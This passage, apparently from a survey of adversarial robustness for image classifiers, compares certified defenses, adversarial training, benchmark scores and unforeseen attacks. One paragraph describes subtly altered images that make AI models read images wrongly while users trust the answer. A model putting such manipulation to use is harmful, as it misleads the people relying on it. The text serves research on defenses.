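Noise also makes pictures harder to recognize. Certified accuracy, the standard measure, is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. On ImageNet, the 2019 classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, which required σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

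### Removing the noise before classifying

The 2019 classifiers had to learn from noisy pictures because an ordinary classifier fails on them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy, and the classifier labels the result. The proof still holds because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, which here consists of both models together. DiffPure, the purification defense from the third section, also combines a diffusion model with a classifier but has no such proof.

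Carlini and colleagues removed all the noise in one step, although diffusion models normally take many. The usual process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to produce details that weren't in the original picture, which mislead the classifier. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

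These are their results on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The columns give the certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius:

| Noise (σ) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, here 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0, but no single value of σ achieves both. A developer has to choose σ first, and with σ = 0.5 the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 67.8%.

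The certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points higher than any earlier result. At radius 3.0 the method did worse than several older ones, the best of which reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image. On CIFAR-10 their best model had a certified accuracy of 79.3% at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%.

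Diffusion denoising is still the usual starting point. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the 2022 ImageNet system as its baseline, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its base classifiers with diffusion denoising. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so its output differs from the clean images the classifier was trained on. They trained the classifier on the noise it handled worst and report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

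### The gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would exceed this radius, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value when spread evenly over all 3,072.

An ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d, where d is the number of input values. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise, no larger ℓ∞ radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For every change with an ℓ2 length greater than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares gives a smoothed classifier that fails. The provable region is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball, though they suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms.

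ImageNet pictures at 224 × 224 pixels have 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees the label only against changes of less than one step out of 255 per value when all values change equally. Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1, certifying that radius would take around 12 billion samples per picture, even if every noisy copy got the same label.

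Larger pictures do stay recognizable under stronger noise. Quadrupling the width and height of a picture lets a classifier average the noise over blocks of 16 pixels, so it can tolerate about four times the σ. The certified ℓ2 radius then grows as fast as √d, so the guarantee per value stays about the same. But this only helps if the extra pixels show the same content in finer detail, and certified radii are still too small for most pictures. None of the methods that Carlini and colleagues compared certified more than 23.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 3.0, about half the radius needed.

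### Networks with limited sensitivity

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Smoothing enforces such a limit from outside the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, however erratic the base classifier is. This value starts at Φ⁻¹(p) or more and must fall to zero before the label loses its majority, so the input must move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

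Lipschitz-bounded networks build the limit into their layers, so there is no need for noise. If the list of scores is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

R = margin / (√2 · L)

The margin is the lead of the top score over the next one. The √2 accounts for an attacker lowering the top score and raising the runner-up at the same time. If each moves by t, the margin shrinks by 2t, but the list of scores moves a distance of only √2 · t. If a network with L = 1 gives "dog" a score of 2.1 and "cat" a score of 1.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is about 0.49. The network produces these scores anyway, so the certificate requires only one forward pass, or run of the model.

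A large margin does not certify robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

A useful L is hard to find. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact value for a neural network is NP-hard. Multiplying the values for the separate layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the bound is about a million, even if the layers never all double the same change. A margin of 0.7 would then certify a radius of less than a millionth. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because it multiplies the margin and L by the same factor.

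Designers therefore aim for layers that can't stretch a change at all. Orthogonal matrices are ideal for this because they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without altering its length, and a chain of them has a bound of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

- Add a penalty to the training loss for weights that aren't orthogonal. This gets close but doesn't strictly guarantee the bound.
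- Compute the weights with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix, and train the numbers that go into the formula. This guarantees the bound but makes training slower.
- Start with orthogonal weights and use a training algorithm that only moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

A network with a known Lipschitz bound L can still have tiny margins. Training therefore also has to encourage large margins, for example with a loss that stays above zero until the correct label's score exceeds every other label's score by √2 · L · ε, where ε is the radius the developer wants to certify.

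### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters and did badly on ImageNet. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters, using an algorithm that keeps the weights orthogonal throughout training. The exact update is slow to compute, so they used a short approximation and corrected the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

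Hu and colleagues also needed a way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Networks usually do this with convolutions, which compute weighted sums of nearby values. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just moves the picture sideways, up or down. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes them with the rest using orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

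These are the CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy at the three usual ℓ2 radii:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million, with generated training pictures | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained only on the original pictures, the larger network was more accurate on unaltered pictures but less robust at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding pictures from a diffusion model corrected it. But more data won't help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 5% each time the training set doubled.

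On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network certified 41.2% at radius 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. A second version, trained for radius 1.0, certified 22.4% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. This is a clear improvement on the 14.2% certified by an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network with 51 million parameters. At 36/255 the gain is smaller than the paper suggests, because its claimed 3-point lead is over a version of BRONet, an 86-million-parameter network from 2025, that was trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet certified 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt, which is more than 20 times its size. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, so it might improve with them.

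### Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds compared

Smoothing has the higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the 2022 system certified 54.3% and the best LipNeXt network 22.4%. Part of this gap could come from data, since the smoothed classifier was trained on many more images. But Carlini and colleagues also tested a system trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and it certified 63.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The largest LipNeXt network certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42, even though it had about six times as many parameters and was also trained on generated images. LipNeXt may be ahead at radius 0.14, but the smoothing results don't include that radius.

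Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for critical security uses because a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%. For 10,000 pictures, that means up to ten incorrect certificates on average. This seems the weaker of their two objections, because the error rate is easy to reduce. When all the noisy copies of a picture get the same label, lowering the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius.

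Computing time is the more serious objection. The CIFAR-10 system with a diffusion model processed 825 noisy copies per second on a data-center graphics processor, so certifying one picture with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 pictures takes two weeks. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies each picture in a single run, so it can check every input to a deployed system.

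The Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, but it depends on correct software and arithmetic. One common method for estimating how far a layer can stretch a change approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers found exploitable flaws in a certifier's published code. In one demonstration, the certifier approved 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Brau and colleagues also warn that because LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, its bound depends on the accuracy of the whole process. Small errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers stretched changes by 0.1% more than assumed, the certified radii would be about 3% too large.

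Smoothing also works with more kinds of model, because it only needs the labels that a model returns. The ImageNet classifier in the 2022 system was a transformer with 305 million parameters. Standard attention layers in transformers aren't Lipschitz, because they multiply the input by itself, so no fixed L limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. Researchers have built modified versions that are Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues know of no such transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

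## Training models to be robust, and what it costs

An ordinary image network has almost no worst-case robustness. RobustBench lists one for CIFAR-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

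min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Developers approximate the maximum with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, followed a common recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures.
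2. Attack each picture with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their original labels.
4. Change the network's parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch. The attacks have to start afresh each time, because the network has changed.

The best attack on the linear classifier in the first section lowers a score of 0.5 by 0.96, to −0.46, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to raise that lower score. The attack subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a weight raises the worst-case score only if its pixel contributes more than ε per unit of weight on average. Adversarial training therefore tends to discard weak evidence, even if thousands of weak clues together would have given an accurate answer on unaltered pictures.

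### Nine times the computing

With a ten-step attack, each parameter update takes eleven forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. The ratio of computation is a little lower, because the attack's backward passes compute gradients only for the picture and not for the parameters, which is about half the work of a full backward pass. If a forward pass is one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. The ten attack steps take 20, so an update on attacked pictures takes about 23. Bartoldson and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which also runs the network on the clean pictures. They estimated that it takes 27 units, nine times as many as ordinary training. Their best model, which classifies pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

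Attacking with a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduces the computation to about 5 units. But the network can learn to give correct answers only where that step lands and stay vulnerable everywhere else, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with FGSM at a budget of 12/255 had 80.23% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so checking clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

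Adding random noise before the step, a method called N-FGSM, raised robust accuracy to 30.17% in the same experiment, and the paper's own noise-free method reached 32.13%. Such repairs don't always work at larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared N-FGSM with ten-step training, which takes more compute, on CIFAR-100. At the smallest of four budgets, N-FGSM trailed by about one point, with 22.68% against 23.78%. At the largest, it fell to zero while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

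### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits robust error into two parts. One is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack, and the other is the share that it gets right until someone attacks them. For the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, these are about 6% and 20%. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

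The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, D measures how far the network's label probabilities move when the picture changes. The developer chooses β, and a larger value usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

Raising β doesn't always trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Going from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

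### Robust overfitting and generated pictures

Adversarial training on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 pictures also leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy, after a certain point, keeps rising on the training pictures but falls on the test pictures (Rice et al., *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020). The network has to give the right answer for every allowed version of each training picture, and it can do this by memorizing details that don't carry over to new pictures.

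One remedy is to stop training early. The developer sets some pictures aside, tests the network on attacked versions of them after each pass through the training data, and keeps the network from the pass where it did best. Rice and colleagues' network has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, about the same as the original TRADES network (53.08%) and well above Madry and colleagues' network (44.04%). Part of the lead over the Madry network may come from Rice and colleagues' use of a wider network.

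More training pictures help much more. Image generators can supply them in almost any number, and RobustBench has results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained with and without them:

| Additional training pictures | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
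| 50 million from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed between these papers, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the generated pictures. Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only the mixture of original and generated pictures. With original pictures alone, their network had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated pictures for every original one, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Leaving out the originals made almost no further difference.

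The quality of the generated pictures matters as well as their quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues made seven sets with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.54 down to 1.65, where a lower FID means the pictures resemble real ones more closely. Better pictures gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing and made additional data more useful. With the worst set, most of any extra computing was better used on a larger network, while with good sets it was best to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

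### Where the scores stand

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues is first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 is second, with 73.10% robust accuracy. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison instead names the MeanSparse model as the most robust, at 75.28%, which is its accuracy under AutoAttack.

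MeanSparse is an extra operation that developers add to a network after adversarial training. The 73.10% comes from an adaptive attack that combines Auto-PGD with BPDA. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show the same reversal for three MeanSparse models:

| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the adaptive attack |
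|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seemed to add one to two points, but the adaptive attack removed more than that. The most likely explanation is gradient masking, and these figures give no evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust.

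Apart from MeanSparse, the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 74.97%, from Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, which has 95.76% clean accuracy. The model isn't on the leaderboard, where the newest models date from 2024. The result is plausible because transformers have no obvious feature that would mask gradients, but a 1.3-point lead is small for a model that has had less outside scrutiny.

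On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the most robust of the 30 models that Bunzel lists is a MeanSparse version of a Swin-L transformer, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was again measured with AutoAttack, and after the CIFAR results it deserves some suspicion. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous record, for a transformer with about a billion parameters trained on about a billion images.

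### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy that an ordinary model would have reached. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, to the best ordinary model and to ordinary models with a matching architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matching architecture |
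|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The last column is the better measure of how much robust training reduces performance, because the best ordinary models often have newer and stronger designs than the robust ones. No robust model beat its matched ordinary model by more than 0.4 points.

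The matching is rough, though. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published result for the same architecture and used a related architecture instead, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. Keeping only exact matches leaves ten models for CIFAR-100 and narrows the gap there from 17.5 points to 14.0. The ordinary networks also come from different sources with different training methods. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 96.0%, while RobustBench's ordinary version has 94.78%.

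Another difficulty probably makes the loss of accuracy from robust training look too small. Many of the robust models were trained on millions of generated images, but the ordinary networks they are compared with were not. An ordinary network trained with the same extra data might be more accurate than the published baseline, which would widen the accuracy gap.

Averages over all 186 models also include many old ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points in accuracy on unaltered pictures, about half the gap for the whole group. Even this smaller gap can mean many more errors. The best ordinary model gets 0.5% of unaltered pictures wrong, while the RobustBench leader gets 6.3% wrong, nearly 13 times as many. A company using the robust model would make those additional errors every day, even if it rarely faced attacks.

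Combining a robust network with an ordinary one recovers some of the accuracy that robust training loses on unaltered pictures. MixedNUTS, which does this, ranks sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 95.19% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 69.71% under attack. Its accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leader's on unaltered pictures and 4.0 points lower under attack.

### How far scaling can go

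If more data and larger networks have helped so much, perhaps enough of both would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures. They fitted the results with a formula of this form:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E does not. Better images lower both B and E. Even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute, the fitted formula gives a robust accuracy of only about 90%.

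The formula was useful at ordinary scales. It indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget then reached 71.59%, about a point higher, and it also takes less computation to run. The formula is less trustworthy far from the data, where nobody can check it against measurements. It predicts that getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the computing behind the paper's best model. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the data-center processors available in 2024.

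Bartoldson and colleagues then investigated why robust accuracy might level off below 100%. Under AutoAttack, their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these pictures. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some of these showed no clearly visible object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class.

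This conflicts with the assumption behind the benchmark that its budget is too small to change a picture's correct label. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the full attacked set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label every picture the model got right. That estimate is very close to the plateau in the formula.

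The match is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The pictures were also designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. Anyone can look at the invalid pictures, so their existence seems well supported, but the exact ceiling does not.

Later results on CIFAR-10 also show slow gains. Wu and colleagues started from a transformer with 71.31% robust accuracy. A larger one reached 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long gave 72.52%. Reaching 74.97% took both a larger network and training five times as long. ImageNet may have more room for improvement, because Wang gained 11.4 points there from scale, but nobody has shown what the limit is.

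More data seems to help much less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes of unlimited size, such as geometric masks and altered styles, so the results aren't comparable with leaderboard scores. Ten times as much data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 points in attack success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a drop of 13.4. At that rate, a 10-point drop would take about 1,500 times as much data. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the two figures partly measure the same effect. Careful selection of the data often mattered more than volume. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly better than models trained on about 155 times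 as many images.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Robust models have nearly always been less accurate on unaltered images, but researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the loss can be unavoidable, using an artificial dataset with one strong clue and many weak ones.

Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the correct class 95% of the time. Each of 3,072 weak clues averages 0.06 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak clue helps very little, but a classifier that adds them all up is right 99.96% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 can shift every weak clue's average from 0.06 to −0.06, and the same classifier is then right 0.04% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time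 with or without the attack.

A better classifier can't avoid this trade-off, because the attack makes the weak clues look exactly as they do in the other class. In this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution itself.

Schmidt and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (2018). Accuracy and robustness may be compatible, but robustness can take far more examples to learn. Suppose each input has 3,072 values. In one class, each value averages either +1 or −1, in a pattern that the developer has to learn, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each value varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5. The developer reverses the signs of the training examples from one class, averages all the examples,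 and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each value by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 98.5% | About 1% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | About 93% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On unaltered inputs, this noise largely cancels out across the 3,072 values, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including the useless ones. Averaging more examples reduces the noise, so the attacker has less to exploit.

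Yang and colleagues took the other side in 2020, arguing that real image datasets don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness, because their classes are well separated. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. Changing a picture by less than ε leaves it less than ε from its own class and more than ε from all the others, so the label stays correct. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from shortcomings in training.

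The separation argument proves that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. The nearest-class rule needs every possible picture of each class, and a developer has only a sample. Distances within a sample can also mislead. The sampled photographs of horses and deer may be far apart even if some horse picture outside the sample is close to a deer picture. Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence of this in pictures that people misclassified after a change of at most 8/255. These make up about 3% of the test set, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness seems real but small for changes of this size.

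The effect of generated pictures is the best evidence that data accounts for much of the rest. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, changing the training pictures raised clean accuracy by 17 points and accuracy under attack by almost as much. If the conflict were mainly structural, the gain in robustness should have lowered clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' best transformer is more accurate on unaltered pictures than RobustBench's ordinary network, but still 3.7 points behind the best ordinary model. Neither theory predicts how much of that gap better training could close.

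## Robustness to attacks the developer did not foresee

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of attack used in training. An unforeseen attack is of a kind the developer neither trained nor tested against, such as a rotation when training covered only small changes to pixel values. Robustness to all changes within a budget ε (a norm ball) carries over only partly to such attacks.

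### What a norm ball leaves out

Take a CIFAR-10 picture whose left half is black and right half is white, with values from 0 to 1. The usual budgets are about 0.031 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Each of these changes leaves the picture easy to recognize but exceeds both budgets:

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the picture sideways by one pixel | 1.00 | 9.80 |
| Blur each row, mixing in a quarter of each neighbouring pixel | 0.25 | 3.46 |
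| Put a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels on the black half | 1.00 | 8.66 |
| Turn a single black pixel white | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Tint the black half by adding 0.06 to its red values | 0.06 | 1.36 |

Rotating the picture by 5 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about 1.4 pixels, so it has much the same effect as the shift. A certificate or a good AutoAttack result at the usual perturbation budgets does not show that a model is robust to any of these changes.

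A larger budget doesn't solve the problem. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, and no classifier could be expected to label the result correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged.

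Their main objection is that real attackers have no reason to respect such a budget. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that looks like a real face to the guards. Spammers and malware authors can build their input from scratch as long as it delivers its payload, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Subtly changing a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, the best-known example in the research, also takes much more work than knocking the sign over.

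In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to an input to be undetectable. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes one. People ask AI models that can read images to check whether a picture is genuine or to compare products. An attacker who subtly alters the picture can make the model describe something else, and users believe the answer because they see nothing wrong with the picture. Small changes are a realistic threat model for these uses, but this doesn't make them one for spam or face recognition.

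### Average and worst-case accuracy over several attacks

With several kinds of attack, there is more than one way to summarize the results. Write Acc(A) for a model's accuracy under attack A, and suppose there are k attacks:

average accuracy = (1/k) Σ Acc(A)

worst-case accuracy = min over A of Acc(A)

These made-up results for two models show how much the choice matters:

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 |
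|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 70% | 50% |
| Recoloring | 80% | 55% |
| Blur | 75% | 50% |
| Rotation | 5% | 45% |
| Average accuracy | 57.5% | 50% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 5% | 45% |

Model 1 has the better average, but an attacker who is free to choose will rotate every picture, and the model will then be wrong 95% of the time.

Union accuracy is stricter still, because it counts a picture as correct only if the model withstands every attack, as in an attack ensemble. Model 2's union accuracy could be as high as 45%, if the other attacks succeed only on pictures where rotation also succeeds, or as low as zero, if together they succeed on every picture where rotation fails.

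### ImageNet-UA

Past a certain point, training a model against stronger versions of one attack can make it less robust to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each against attacks it hadn't been trained on. A score of 100 means the model did as well as one trained against that attack. Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against six other kinds of attack, including warping, fog and snow, fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At 32/255, that average was 31.8.

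A rewritten version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, with later updates), has 19 attacks and uses eight of them for its main score. Each attack is a formula that applies a visual effect to the picture, with settings δ that the attacker can adjust:

altered picture = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the snow attack, for instance, δ controls the brightness of individual snowflakes, and PGD searches for the most harmful settings. The attacks still have a budget, but it limits the effect's settings rather than the change to each pixel. The other attacks warp the picture, lower its resolution, alter its compressed JPEG representation, or overlay wood grain, coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), striped noise or shifted colour bands.

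Developers may not use the eight test attacks when building a defense. These are some of the results on ImageNet at medium strength:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | Average over eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
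| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, kaleidoscope) |

People had much less trouble with the altered pictures. In a test with 200 ImageNet classes, they correctly labelled 91.2% of the altered pictures and 95.4% of the originals. Their accuracy was only 80.2% on the attack with shifted colour bands, so some of those pictures may no longer have a clear correct label.

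Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need ℓp robustness to do well against unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large supports this on average accuracy, where it beats both robust ResNets despite having no measured ℓ∞ robustness. But an attacker could make it misclassify every picture by using the JPEG attack or ordinary PGD. So the claim by Carlini and colleagues that robustness to small changes is necessary still holds when the attacker can choose the method.

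DINOv2's lead is also uncertain. Its 15.3% accuracy under PGD fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, while the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight test attacks rely on ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may also be much too high.

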